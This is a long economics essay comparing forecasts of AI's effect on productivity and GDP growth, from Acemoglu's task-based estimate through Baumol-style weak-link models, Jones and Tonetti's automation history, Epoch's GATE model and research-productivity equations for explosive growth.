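None of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is more than about three times Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply to produce a tenfold gap. On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for nearly half of that gap, and the share of tasks where AI pays for itself accounts for another third. Aghion and Bunel also calculated an estimate of 0.07 points a year using the lowest plausible value of every input and 1.24 points using the highest, which puts Acemoglu's estimate at the bottom of their range.

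Penn Wharton's forecast and the OECD's first one fall between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. According to Cunningham, the OECD's economists assume a 30 percent cost saving, close to Acemoglu's figure for labour, but also trace how savings spread between industries. If AI makes legal advice cheaper, every firm that hires lawyers benefits. But industries that AI barely improves take up a growing share of spending, which reduces the overall gain. The OECD's economists later raised their range from 0.25–0.6 points of TFP a year to 0.3–0.9 points, so the top is now above Aghion and Bunel's estimate. himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025), a post on a Japanese economics blog, includes the later version's abstract.

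Penn Wharton's forecasters start with 40 percent of GDP exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's share, and a labour saving that grows from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. But they assume firms will only ever find it profitable to automate 23 percent of the exposed tasks, which leaves a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035. The IMF's economists also use 23 percent for Europe, along with Acemoglu's other inputs. Three of the low forecasts therefore depend on the same figure, so they support one another less than independent estimates would.

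### Where the numbers came from

The 23 percent comes from a 2024 study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. They asked when a firm would save money by having software do the visual part of a job, such as checking a bakery's ingredients for spoilage. Acemoglu applied their figure to all exposed tasks, including writing and programming. He warned that this was "not an innocuous step" but had no other source.

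Aghion and Bunel object that the 23 percent figure is based on costs at the time of the study, so using it for the next decade assumes that AI will get no cheaper. In Svanberg's scenarios, the share rises to about 50 percent in ten years if costs fall by 22 percent a year, as computing costs had been, and to about 80 percent if costs halve every year. Acemoglu replies that cheaper chips do not make programmers or data cheaper, so the cost of a finished system falls more slowly. His point is fair for custom vision systems, which a firm has to build and train for each use, but it applies less to a general chatbot that millions of people can use as it is. Still, raising the share to 80 percent would lift Acemoglu's total only to 2.3 percent over the decade.

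Acemoglu's 20 percent for exposure comes from research by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had the 2023 language model GPT-4 rate more than 19,000 work tasks. Their ratings allowed for software that developers might later build around such models. Acemoglu then counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study that rated the abilities each occupation requires instead of its tasks. That study measured shares of tasks, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the share of GDP was similar. Their exposure figure is probably too high for the formula, since a job can require many abilities that AI has and still include a lot of work that AI can't do.

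The estimates of labour savings came from three experiments. Office workers finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster with an early version of ChatGPT. Customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved problems about 14 percent faster. Programmers using an assistant descended from GPT-3 set up a simple web server 56 percent faster. Acemoglu averaged the first two results and left out the programmers, because their task was unusually well defined and the assistant had been trained on many examples like it. Aghion and Bunel included all three. They also used the customer service agents' later gain of about 25 percent, because the agents improved over their first few months with the tool.

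Developers have replaced all of these models several times since. In the experiments, a person did the job with AI's help, but Korinek and colleagues report that in about three quarters of the work customers send to Anthropic's model Claude through its programming interface, the model carries out the task itself. Acemoglu had cited the small share of firms investing in AI in 2019, under 1.5 percent, as one reason to think that even the 0.66 percent estimate was too high. Census Bureau surveys found 18 percent of American firms using AI in late 2025.

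The newer figures allow a rough check on Acemoglu's forecast. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected tasks that make up 14 percent of the economy's labour, and that by mid-2026 people used it for a tenth of the work in those tasks. That is 1.4 percent of all work, well below the 4.6 percent Acemoglu expected after ten years. Based on workplace trials, they assume a labour saving of 26 to 36 percent, so his 27 percent has held up better than his other inputs. With their labour share of 60 percent and a saving in the middle of that range, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 0.3 percent so far. Acemoglu's total, spread evenly over the decade from 2024, would have produced about 0.16 percent by mid-2026. The economy is probably ahead of his forecast, and AI use is still growing.

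Anthropic put data on the use of Claude into Acemoglu's framework and got a much larger estimate than his, 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to the blogger adhikars11 (2026) in *AI Economics*. Conversations with Claude suggest that it cuts the time for a typical task by about 80 percent. But records of these conversations don't show how long users spent checking the answers afterwards, and people bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so the workplace trials are better evidence for a forecast about the whole economy.

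Updating the inputs therefore raises the estimate a lot, perhaps to several times Acemoglu's. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator built on the formula, lets readers try their own values. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, the gain is about 0.5 points a year up to 2030. Even the generous case in the table adds only about one point a year.

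### What the formula leaves out

Even with the highest possible inputs, this method can't forecast explosive growth over a decade. Suppose AI could do everything people now do at work, firms used it everywhere, and it cost nothing. The first three inputs would all be 100 percent, and the gain would equal labour's share of cost, 55 percent. Spread over ten years, that is about 4.5 points a year. With Acemoglu's allowance for extra capital, GDP would grow about 7 points a year faster. The forecast is limited because the formula counts only savings on today's work and leaves out the value of any additional AI workers that firms could build.

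Extra investment matters more than Acemoglu allows. When a machine takes over a task, firms need capital to do what workers did before, and the displaced workers can produce something else. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP is 3.1 percent higher by 2030 and GDP is 8.3 percent higher, whereas Acemoglu's multiple would give a GDP gain of only 5.4 percent. In their extreme scenario, TFP is 13.4 percent higher and GDP 32.4 percent higher. AI adds an average of about 2 points a year to TFP growth from 2024 in that scenario, but the average hides a faster pace at the end, with more than 6 points added in the final year.

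A task can also keep getting cheaper after a machine takes it over. Jones and Tonetti point out that firms tend to switch to a machine when it costs about the same as a worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. In their historical data the difference is at least 3 percentage points a year. If 4.6 percent of the economy's work moved to machines that improved 3 points a year faster than people, TFP would at first grow about 0.14 points a year faster, twice Acemoglu's estimate. The gain would continue after the ten years, but it would shrink if spending on those tasks fell as they became cheaper.

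The formula leaves out new products and new kinds of work because it counts only savings on existing tasks. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity more than these savings do. He leaves useful new tasks out of his estimate but tries to quantify harmful ones, such as manipulative social media. In an experiment he cites, students valued a month of TikTok or Instagram at $53 on average, yet would have paid $19 to get everyone they knew off the platform. This is a good reason to think GDP will overstate how much AI improves people's lives, but it doesn't help us estimate how much AI will add to GDP.

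Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound because it also leaves out faster research. They name another omission that could make the estimate too high. A few large technology companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs, and could keep out competitors who would have made better use of it. Leaving out research may not matter much over a period as short as ten years. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, though their model leaves out some ways research and automation could speed each other up.

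### The case for counting only what economists can measure

Acemoglu could answer that a forecast for the next ten years should rest on observed effects. Anyone can check his four inputs and replace the ones they dislike, as Aghion and Bunel did, but they can't do the same for the value of products that don't exist yet. A forecaster who includes a guess about that value can reach almost any number. Acemoglu has also defended the size of his result, saying, "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years."

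He also argues that the experiments overstate AI's savings because they tested tasks he classes as easy, such as drafting a press release. To find out how much of the exposed work is hard, he and an assistant sorted the tasks partly by their verbs, with "compute", "transcribe" and "draft" marking easy tasks and "advise", "diagnose" and "testify" marking hard ones. They classed about 73 percent of the exposed work, weighted by wages, as easy. For the hard tasks he assumed a labour saving of 7 percent, half of what the customer service agents achieved, which lowered his estimate of the total gain from 0.66 to 0.53 percent.

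The 7 percent is a guess, as Acemoglu more or less acknowledges, since AI had hardly been used for hard tasks when he wrote. It makes little difference to his result, because the gain would only return to 0.66 percent if AI saved as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. The distinction between easy and hard tasks matters far more for estimating how much work is exposed to AI, because AI that became good at advising and diagnosing would also become useful for many tasks where he assumed it would save nothing.

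Aghion and Bunel's other method gives the cautious forecasters some support. They looked at how much labour productivity growth rose when earlier technologies spread. In Europe, growth rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in the 1920s and early 1930s, as factories adopted electricity. In the United States, it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent as computers and the internet spread. These increases of 1.3 and 0.8 points include the effects of new products, extra investment and everything else the formula omits, but are still only about a point a year. However, the comparison holds only if AI has effects of the same size, which people who expect explosive growth deny.

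### What the railways saved

Historians have tried a similar calculation on railways, a technology whose effects are complete. In the early 1960s many of them thought American growth in the nineteenth century would have been impossible without railways. Robert Fogel, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, tested this in a 1964 book. He estimated what it would have cost to move the farm goods that railways carried in 1890 by canal, river and wagon instead, then subtracted what the railways charged. The saving was less than 3 percent of gross national product, a measure similar to GDP. Extending the method to all freight gives about 5 percent. By this estimate, the country would have reached its 1890 income only a year or two later without railways.

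Fogel counted the saving on everything railways carried in 1890, including goods that nobody would have shipped by wagon, so his estimate is too high. Acemoglu and the other AI forecasters instead count the saving on the amount of each task that people did before AI. If AI makes legal letters so cheap that people write ten times as many, the formula includes only the letters they would have written anyway, and the estimate is too low.

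Critics soon objected that freight bills leave out much of what railways did. Paul David argued in 1969 that cheap transport also let factories serve larger markets and lower their costs as they grew, an effect Fogel had not counted. Later researchers could measure such effects county by county, and Fogel's answer for farming held up well. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck used farmland values to estimate in 2016 that losing the railways would have cost about 3.2 percent of national product a year.

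But when Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg studied manufacturing, they found that without railways, American productivity in 1890 would have been roughly a quarter lower. Many factories had been too small, in that another worker or machine would have produced goods worth much more than it cost. Railways led those factories to expand, and the country gained the difference. Hulten's theorem assumes that no such differences exist, so a forecaster who uses it will miss these gains.

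If Hornbeck and Rotemberg are right, the railways raised productivity by about a third, roughly six times the estimate based on freight savings. Over the sixty years after the first American lines opened, that is still only about half a percentage point of growth a year. Multiplying the AI estimates by six would raise Acemoglu's to about 0.4 points a year and the generous case to about 6 points. One technology is weak evidence for such a correction, and AI might need a larger or smaller one, but 6 points would be well above what most economists expect and well below explosive growth.

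## Expecting the slowest tasks to hold back the whole economy

Adding up savings on today's tasks works well only while the savings are small. Once a task becomes very cheap, the work that hasn't improved starts to limit what the economy can produce. Economists call a task a weak link if it is hard to improve and hard to do without. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what the computer should work out.

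The rule of thumb is to base growth forecasts on the slowest essential tasks and pay less attention to the fastest. It applies even if AI becomes extraordinarily good at most of what people do.

### Why spending moves toward whatever stays expensive

The economist William Baumol described the mechanism in the 1960s, using live music as an example. A string quartet still takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Beethoven's day. Factory workers now produce and earn far more per hour, so orchestras have to pay musicians more to keep them from taking other jobs. Concerts therefore become expensive compared with factory goods. The same happens to teaching and nursing, and these services take up a growing share of spending because people don't want to do without them. An economy's growth rate is an average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by spending, so it drifts toward the rate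 of the sectors that improve slowly.

Suppose half of all spending goes to tasks that then become a hundred times cheaper, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so cheap tasks are poor substitutes for expensive ones. The cheaper tasks' share of spending falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. If workers no longer needed for those tasks move to the others, output rises to 3.3 times its original level. Even if the cheaper tasks became free, output would rise only to 4 times its original level.

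Baumol's observation has held up well. William Nordhaus estimated in 2008 that the shift toward sectors with slow productivity growth had cut American productivity growth by a little over half a percentage point a year in the second half of the twentieth century. In 2003 Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth had declared Baumol's disease cured because productivity growth in services had sped up after 1995, but overall productivity growth slowed again within a few years.

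Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They showed that even when machines do nearly everything, an economy can keep growing at a steady rate while capital earns a stable share of income well below 100 percent. Automating another task raises capital's share, but the falling cost of tasks already automated lowers it. Weak links in research can also prevent explosive growth by limiting what automated researchers achieve.

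### What unlimited output of some tasks is worth

Economists usually describe weak links with a production function in which tasks are the inputs:

1/Y^r = a₁/Y₁^r + a₂/Y₂^r + …, where r = (1−e)/e

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task, the a's are fixed weights, and e is the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 here. Each term on the right measures one task's drag on output, which is larger when the task is scarcer. In a competitive economy, a task's share of the total drag equals its share of spending.

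Now suppose that AI supplies unlimited amounts of the tasks that account for a share s of spending. Their terms fall to zero, and the right-hand side shrinks to 1−s of its old value. Solving for Y shows that output rises by the factor

(1−s)^(−e/(1−e))

If e is 0.5, r is 1 and the formula works like a journey in stages. Speeding up half of the journey cuts the total time by at most half, even if that half becomes instantaneous. The table shows the gain for other elasticities.

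| Elasticity | Half of tasks become free | Half become free, and workers and machines move to the rest | 95% become free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 times | 2.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 20 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 32 times | 160,000 times |

According to the blog Conversable Economist, Jones calculated that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour and with it half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives this much-repeated figure (top left) for an elasticity of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes to his recent work. In March, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) had reached almost the same number by assuming that a third of the economy is automated and the elasticity is 0.3. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating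 half the economy would raise GDP by 100 percent.

The 19 percent figure also assumes nothing else changes. When AI takes over half of the work, the people and machines that used to do it become available for the other half. If they were as productive there as those already doing that work, output of the remaining tasks would double, and the gain would be about 140 percent. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so the lower figure is a better guide to the first few years and the higher one to later decades. Neither figure includes the extra investment that a richer economy could afford.

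### Jones and Tonetti's history of automation

The formula describes a single jump, but growth depends on how quickly machines take over tasks and how quickly the machines then improve. Jones and Tonetti estimated both from American data going back to 1950. They divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

The baseline covers every source of growth other than machines, including people getting better at their tasks. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve each year than people do. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. Nearly all TFP growth came from machines, and people hardly improved at individual tasks. To show why the second result is plausible, Jones and Tonetti ask whether a college graduate without a computer is much better at writing essays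 today than in 1950.

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them in each decade. The estimated share of tasks automated in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, later TFP growth would have been at least 87 percent lower, even if machines had improved just as fast, because the improvements would have been limited to tasks that made up a shrinking share of total cost.

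These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's figures for the rate of automation. If the true rate was half as high, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They put the machines' lead at 5 points or more across all the industries they studied in that version, and at 3 or more in the March version.

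### A slow acceleration and a fast one

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a feedback loop. Higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. An approximate formula gives the strength of the loop:

strength ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1−e)) / initial growth of output

If the strength is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating until it explodes. The strength is about 1 if automation continues at its historical rate of 1.7 percent, people improve by 0.5 percent a year, output grows by 3 percent and the elasticity is 0.3. It rises to about 2 at the computer industry's automation rate of about 4 percent.

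When AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In Jones's May 2026 slides, which use an updated model, growth is about a tenth of a point higher. The other case in the slides is called "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In this case, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing, and growth rises from 4.7 percent at the start to 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. In the March version, growth in 2040 was just under 10 percent. The simulations begin in 2020, but American incomes have grown far more slowly than 4.7 percent a year since then, so 2030 and 2040 are best read as ten and twenty years after such a change begins.

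Whether some tasks always need people makes little difference this century if automation continues at its historical pace, but it makes a large difference in the fast case. Jones and Tonetti simulated each case under three assumptions: machines eventually do everything, 3 percent of tasks stay permanently out of reach, or the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero without reaching it. At the historical pace, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. Later, growth explodes if machines can do everything, and otherwise falls toward 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

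The elasticity could also change the eventual outcome. If it is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the approximate formula gives a strength of 1.3 at the historical automation rate. That is enough for an explosion, though probably one more than a century away. In Jones's summary, growth could explode, "but slowly". The weak-link model therefore gives economists a reason to expect ordinary growth for the next few decades only if automation continues at roughly its past pace.

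### Why Epoch's model grows so much faster

Epoch's model of AI and the economy, GATE, also includes weak links, yet it produces very fast growth early on. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes how the model connects investment in computing power and algorithms to the automation of work and then to output. Potlogea and Ho report that in the default simulation, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth of more than 30 percent a year requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

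GATE makes tasks easier to substitute for one another than Jones and Tonetti do. Its substitution parameter of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, twice their 0.3. If 30 percent of labour tasks became free and displaced workers moved to the rest, the effective supply of labour would rise by about 150 percent at GATE's elasticity and about 65 percent at theirs. Even the larger gain equals only about five years of growth at 20 percent a year, so GATE can sustain such growth only because AI keeps taking over more tasks.

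The models differ more in their pace of automation. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, machines would need 21 years to take over 30 percent of the tasks people do today. At the computer industry's rate, they would need about nine. GATE starts in 2025 and has growth of 23 percent in 2027, so its machines must take over that 30 percent in about two years. It also has no delay between AI becoming able to do a task and firms using it.

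The models also differ on investment. In GATE, AI investment in the first year is $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Jones and Tonetti hold investment in all types of capital at 20 percent of output, regardless of the return. Faster research doesn't explain the gap between the forecasts, because GATE leaves out TFP growth.

To slow growth in their model, Potlogea and Ho made investors less sure that AI would ever do more than 30 percent of tasks, assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value they create, and stopped displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. They concluded that Baumol's effect restrains growth less than sceptics think. It might be fairer to conclude that the effect restrains growth less when automation is very fast, an assumption sceptics would dispute.

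Jones has also written an extreme scenario with Korinek and colleagues in which automation is fast and growth reaches 15 percent, even though the elasticity is 0.5 and physical work is still a weak link. Someone who accepts weak links but expects AI to spread through office work within a few years can therefore forecast double-digit growth, at least for a while.

### Objections to the slow forecast

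Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, admires Jones and Tonetti's account of the past but finds little in their model that is specific to AI. In the model, a new idea improves machines on every task at once, whereas Coey expects inventors to concentrate on bottlenecks because those offer the most profit. Jones and Tonetti could answer that this incentive isn't new. Their account already assumes that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first, and expensive hospitals and schools have for decades rewarded anyone who could make them more productive. The historical rate of automation already reflects the effect of those rewards, but not what inventors could do with AI that could research any bottleneck they chose.

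Coey also proposes adding digital workers, AI systems that firms can multiply by investing in them. The model already includes them in a formal sense. It treats machines and people as perfect substitutes within each task, so a digital worker is a machine that is good at many tasks. Coey's objection is stronger as a criticism of the model's numbers. Jones and Tonetti's fast case uses the computer industry's record from 1987 to 2017, when machines took over that industry's tasks one at a time, but a general-purpose AI system could take over many tasks at once.

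A related complaint is that AI may change parameters the model treats as fixed, including how much new knowledge a given amount of research produces. The two simulations partly address this, since Jones and Tonetti regard them as extremes and expect the future to be a mix of both. But the fast case is extreme only by historical standards. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

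Bayesian Investor, a blogger who expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, doubts that human labour will remain a bottleneck for long. He thinks robots will match a typical worker at general labour around the end of this decade. If he is right, it will no longer matter how easily automated tasks can substitute for human ones, and energy or materials will become the bottleneck. His evidence is mostly that AI can complete rapidly longer computer tasks, and he assumes that this trend carries over to physical work. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, is equally impressed by what AI can do on a computer but is more cautious about robots. On the podcast Justified Posteriors, he said researchers most often expect a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen in the early 2030s. He thinks an affordable general-purpose robot that can dig a fence-post hole is much further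 off.

Bayesian Investor also doubts that every weak link matters for growth. Humans may continue to care for dementia patients, but a company that uses robots to build more robots doesn't need that care. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single final product is used for consumption, investment and research, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers slows the construction of chip factories just as much as it slows child care. If the remaining weak links were mainly in services for households, the part of the economy that builds machines could grow much faster than their model allows. Total GDP would then depend on how much of their income people invested.

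### What Moll and Imas think double-digit growth requires

Moll and Imas accept that growth can explode in theory. They show that a slightly extended version of the growth model they teach undergraduates will do it, because automation removes the diminishing returns that normally limit investment. Their objection is that the theory needs five conditions to hold together within the next ten to fifteen years:

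1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting to things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

The second condition is the reverse of Baumol's observation. It can fail even if AI can do everything, because some customers will want a human teacher or priest whatever a machine can do. Better technology may not remove this kind of weak link, because it depends on people's tastes.

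The demand argument is the reason for the third condition. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that the people who lose their jobs to automation are also the people who buy the products, so an economy that automates most work could lose its customers. Imas noticed that every forecast in Cunningham's collection is positive and that the theoretical papers he read didn't consider such a collapse in demand. Korinek and colleagues' model also leaves it out.

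Their extreme scenario nevertheless gives an idea of how large the problem could be. By 2030, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, so workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI. Capital income is about 80 percent higher, which means practically all the additional income goes to people who own capital. Workers as a group could still afford what they bought before, even if many individuals could not. Sales of the additional output would depend on owners spending their gains or investing them in more machines. Owners would probably invest as long as AI remained very profitable, but they would need to expect that customers would eventually buy what the machines produced.

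The five conditions aren't equally necessary. The extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth with little help from faster research and no additional automation of physical work. A short period of double-digit growth therefore doesn't require explosive technological progress or automation of the whole economy, though a long one might. The conditions are also related, since AI good enough to automate most work would probably automate a lot of research too. Multiplying five separate probabilities would therefore understate the chance of double-digit growth.

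Moll has bet on growth staying below 15 percent a year through 2033. He and Imas arrive at their baseline of 4 to 5 percent partly by asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years. Doubling income in that time seems like a lot to most people, but it requires only 4.7 percent annual growth. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but people's sense of what seems like a lot comes from living with 2 percent growth, so the exercise is a form of extrapolation and has the same weaknesses.

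Economists suspect that AI insiders also extrapolate, from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. Programmers' work has changed faster than almost anyone else's, and they may expect hospitals and building sites to change as quickly.

Even in software, work other than writing code can hold back the gains from AI. Someone still has to choose what to build, test it and make it work with other systems. Suppose writing code accounts for a third of the cost of a new release, and AI triples the amount of code. With an elasticity of 0.5, the number of releases rises by only about 29 percent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 50 percent.

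### Signs of weak links in the data

The weak-link rule has done better than some confident predictions about jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the many parts of the job besides reading scans. He also gives the example of self-driving cars, which completed a desert race in 2005. More than twenty years later, people still do most of the driving.

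Nordhaus proposed a more systematic set of tests for an approaching economic singularity, his term for growth that keeps accelerating because of computers. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms and households would spend a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. Capital's share of income would climb toward 100 percent, and productivity growth would speed up. Most of the tests in his 2021 version came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

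Jones and Tonetti's data extend some of these tests to more recent years. Payments for the use of computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of private business income during the boom of the late 1990s, but have since fallen to 3 percent. The share fell even though firms used vastly more computing power, because its price dropped so far. An elasticity below 1 predicts this result. Capital's overall share did rise, from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, but at that pace it would take about 150 years to reach 100 percent. The computer figures date from 2024, before much of the recent spending on data centres, so the trend may have turned since.

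### When the rule misleads

A forecast based on weak links assumes that the forecaster knows which tasks will remain weak links. Baumol's example of the string quartet shows how that assumption can fail. A live performance still takes four musicians as long as it ever did, but recordings let millions of people hear one for almost nothing, so musicians' time no longer limits how much music people can hear. AI might similarly bypass the need for some of the work that looks irreplaceable today.

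The forecaster also has to know the elasticity, and economists disagree about it. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because the studies also capture firms switching tasks from people to machines. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, and mention estimates above 1. At 1 or more, no task is essential, and unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. All these estimates come from an economy in which machines could do only certain kinds of work. Firms usually find more ways around a shortage over time, so a value that fits the next five years may be too low for the next thirty.

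Wages could give an early sign of whether slow tasks are still holding back the economy. If physical work remains scarce while AI takes over office work, pay for electricians and nurses should rise quickly. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, wages outside cognitive occupations are 34 percent higher by 2030 than they would have been without AI, while cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower. If capable robots arrived, pay for electricians and nurses would stop rising and probably begin to fall, and forecasts of slow growth would lose much of their justification.

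## Expecting new ideas to keep getting harder to find

Researchers sometimes remove a weak link by discovering a way around it, so the case for slow growth depends partly on how much AI can speed up discovery. Many economists doubt that AI will speed it up much, because the United States has multiplied its research effort many times since the 1930s without growing any faster. If each discovery makes the next one harder, millions of AI researchers will soon face the same difficulty human researchers have.

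This rule of thumb has already held up better than Paul Romer's Nobel-winning model, in which growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, points out that data from post-war America completely contradict that prediction.

### How much harder ideas have become

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the pace of progress with the effort behind it:

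research productivity = growth rate of technology / research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the pay of highly skilled workers, so laboratories and equipment count as well as people. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity is growth in total factor productivity (TFP) per unit of that effort. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year. At that rate, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. Effort doubled only about every 16 years, and TFP growth fell by nearly half.

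National figures could mislead if researchers were spreading themselves over more and more products, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at single products. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Research productivity fell by a factor of about five for new drugs between 1970 and 2015, and by roughly 5 percent a year for corn and soybean yields.

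Economists disagree about the cause. According to Ritter, many economists think that discoveries have become harder to make, while the White House science office seems to blame funding agencies and universities. If bad institutions explain much of the decline, discoveries haven't become as much harder as the figures suggest, though AI researchers might have to work within the same institutions.

Part of the difficulty may also apply only to people. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the weak-link model) showed that American inventors were becoming more specialised, relying more on teams and getting their first patent at a later age. He attributed this to the growing amount they have to learn first. Developers can train an AI model on a whole field once and then copy it. Smith (2026) argues in *A golden age of science is coming* that AI can also do things that even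 groups of human researchers can't. If so, research productivity may fall more slowly for AI than Bloom and colleagues found it did for people.

### The equation for growth in ideas

Economists who accept these findings usually describe technological progress with an equation like this one:

g = c R^m A^(−b)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and c is a constant that sets the units. The exponent m measures how much an increase in effort immediately speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

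For g to stay constant, the boost from growing effort has to cancel the drag from advancing technology. R^m grows at m times the growth rate of R, and A^(−b) shrinks at b times g, so

m × growth of R = b × g

which gives

g = (m/b) × growth of R

Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that 1 percent more research eventually raises TFP by 0.32 percent, which means m/b is about 1/3. Research effort growing by 4 percent a year then produces TFP growth of 1.3 percent, roughly what the United States has had. Effort growing by 30 percent a year would produce 10 percent. Falling research productivity therefore keeps growth low only while research effort grows slowly. Human research effort has to grow slowly in the long run, because a country eventually runs out of people to turn into scientists. *Draft for comment*, a forum essay on stagnation, argues that readers outside economics have misunderstood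 the findings of Bloom and colleagues, and that ideas can get harder to find without causing stagnation.

In the chip industry, for example, research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, yet transistor density grew by about 35 percent a year for four decades. Research effort grew by only about 7 percent a year, so m/b for chips is around 5. Someone looking only at falling research productivity would have expected Moore's Law to end long before it did.

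A single large increase in research effort can also advance technology a great deal before its effect on growth fades. Suppose AI multiplied research effort a hundredfold overnight and effort then stayed flat. If m is 1, b is 3 and technology was growing at 1.3 percent a year beforehand, technology improves by 70 percent in the first year and more than triples in ten years. By then it is growing at about 3 percent a year and slowing down. Growth fades, as the economists' rule predicts, but it averages 13 percent a year over the decade. With more duplication, so that m is 0.5 and b is 1.5, technology only doubles in the ten years.

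All these figures assume that a ratio measured while research effort grew by a few percent a year still holds when effort explodes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research under such conditions among the things economists have yet to measure. Researchers might get in one another's way far more when their number grows a hundredfold than when it grows by 4 percent.

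### When better technology supplies the researchers

So far research effort has grown for reasons outside the equation. With AI, better technology could itself increase research effort, by making chips cheaper, software more efficient and the economy richer. Let k be the percentage by which effort rises when technology improves by 1 percent, and let n be the growth of effort from other causes. Then

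growth of R = n + k g

and putting this into the long-run result gives

g = (m/b) n / (1 − (m/b) k)

With m/b at 1/3 and n at 4 percent, growth is 1.3 percent if k is 0, 2 percent if k is 1 and 8 percent if k is 2.5. When k reaches 3, the denominator is zero and there is no longer a steady growth rate, because each improvement leads to enough extra research to produce the next one at least as quickly.

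An ordinary economy falls well short of that condition. Technology that is 1 percent better makes the economy about 1.6 percent richer once investment has caught up, so if research spending rises in proportion, k is about 1.6. AI has to add something else to raise k to 3.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive (a technological loop), and higher output pays for more research (an economic loop). Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation that follows recent trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere, and the model reaches a singularity, where growth has no limit, within six years.

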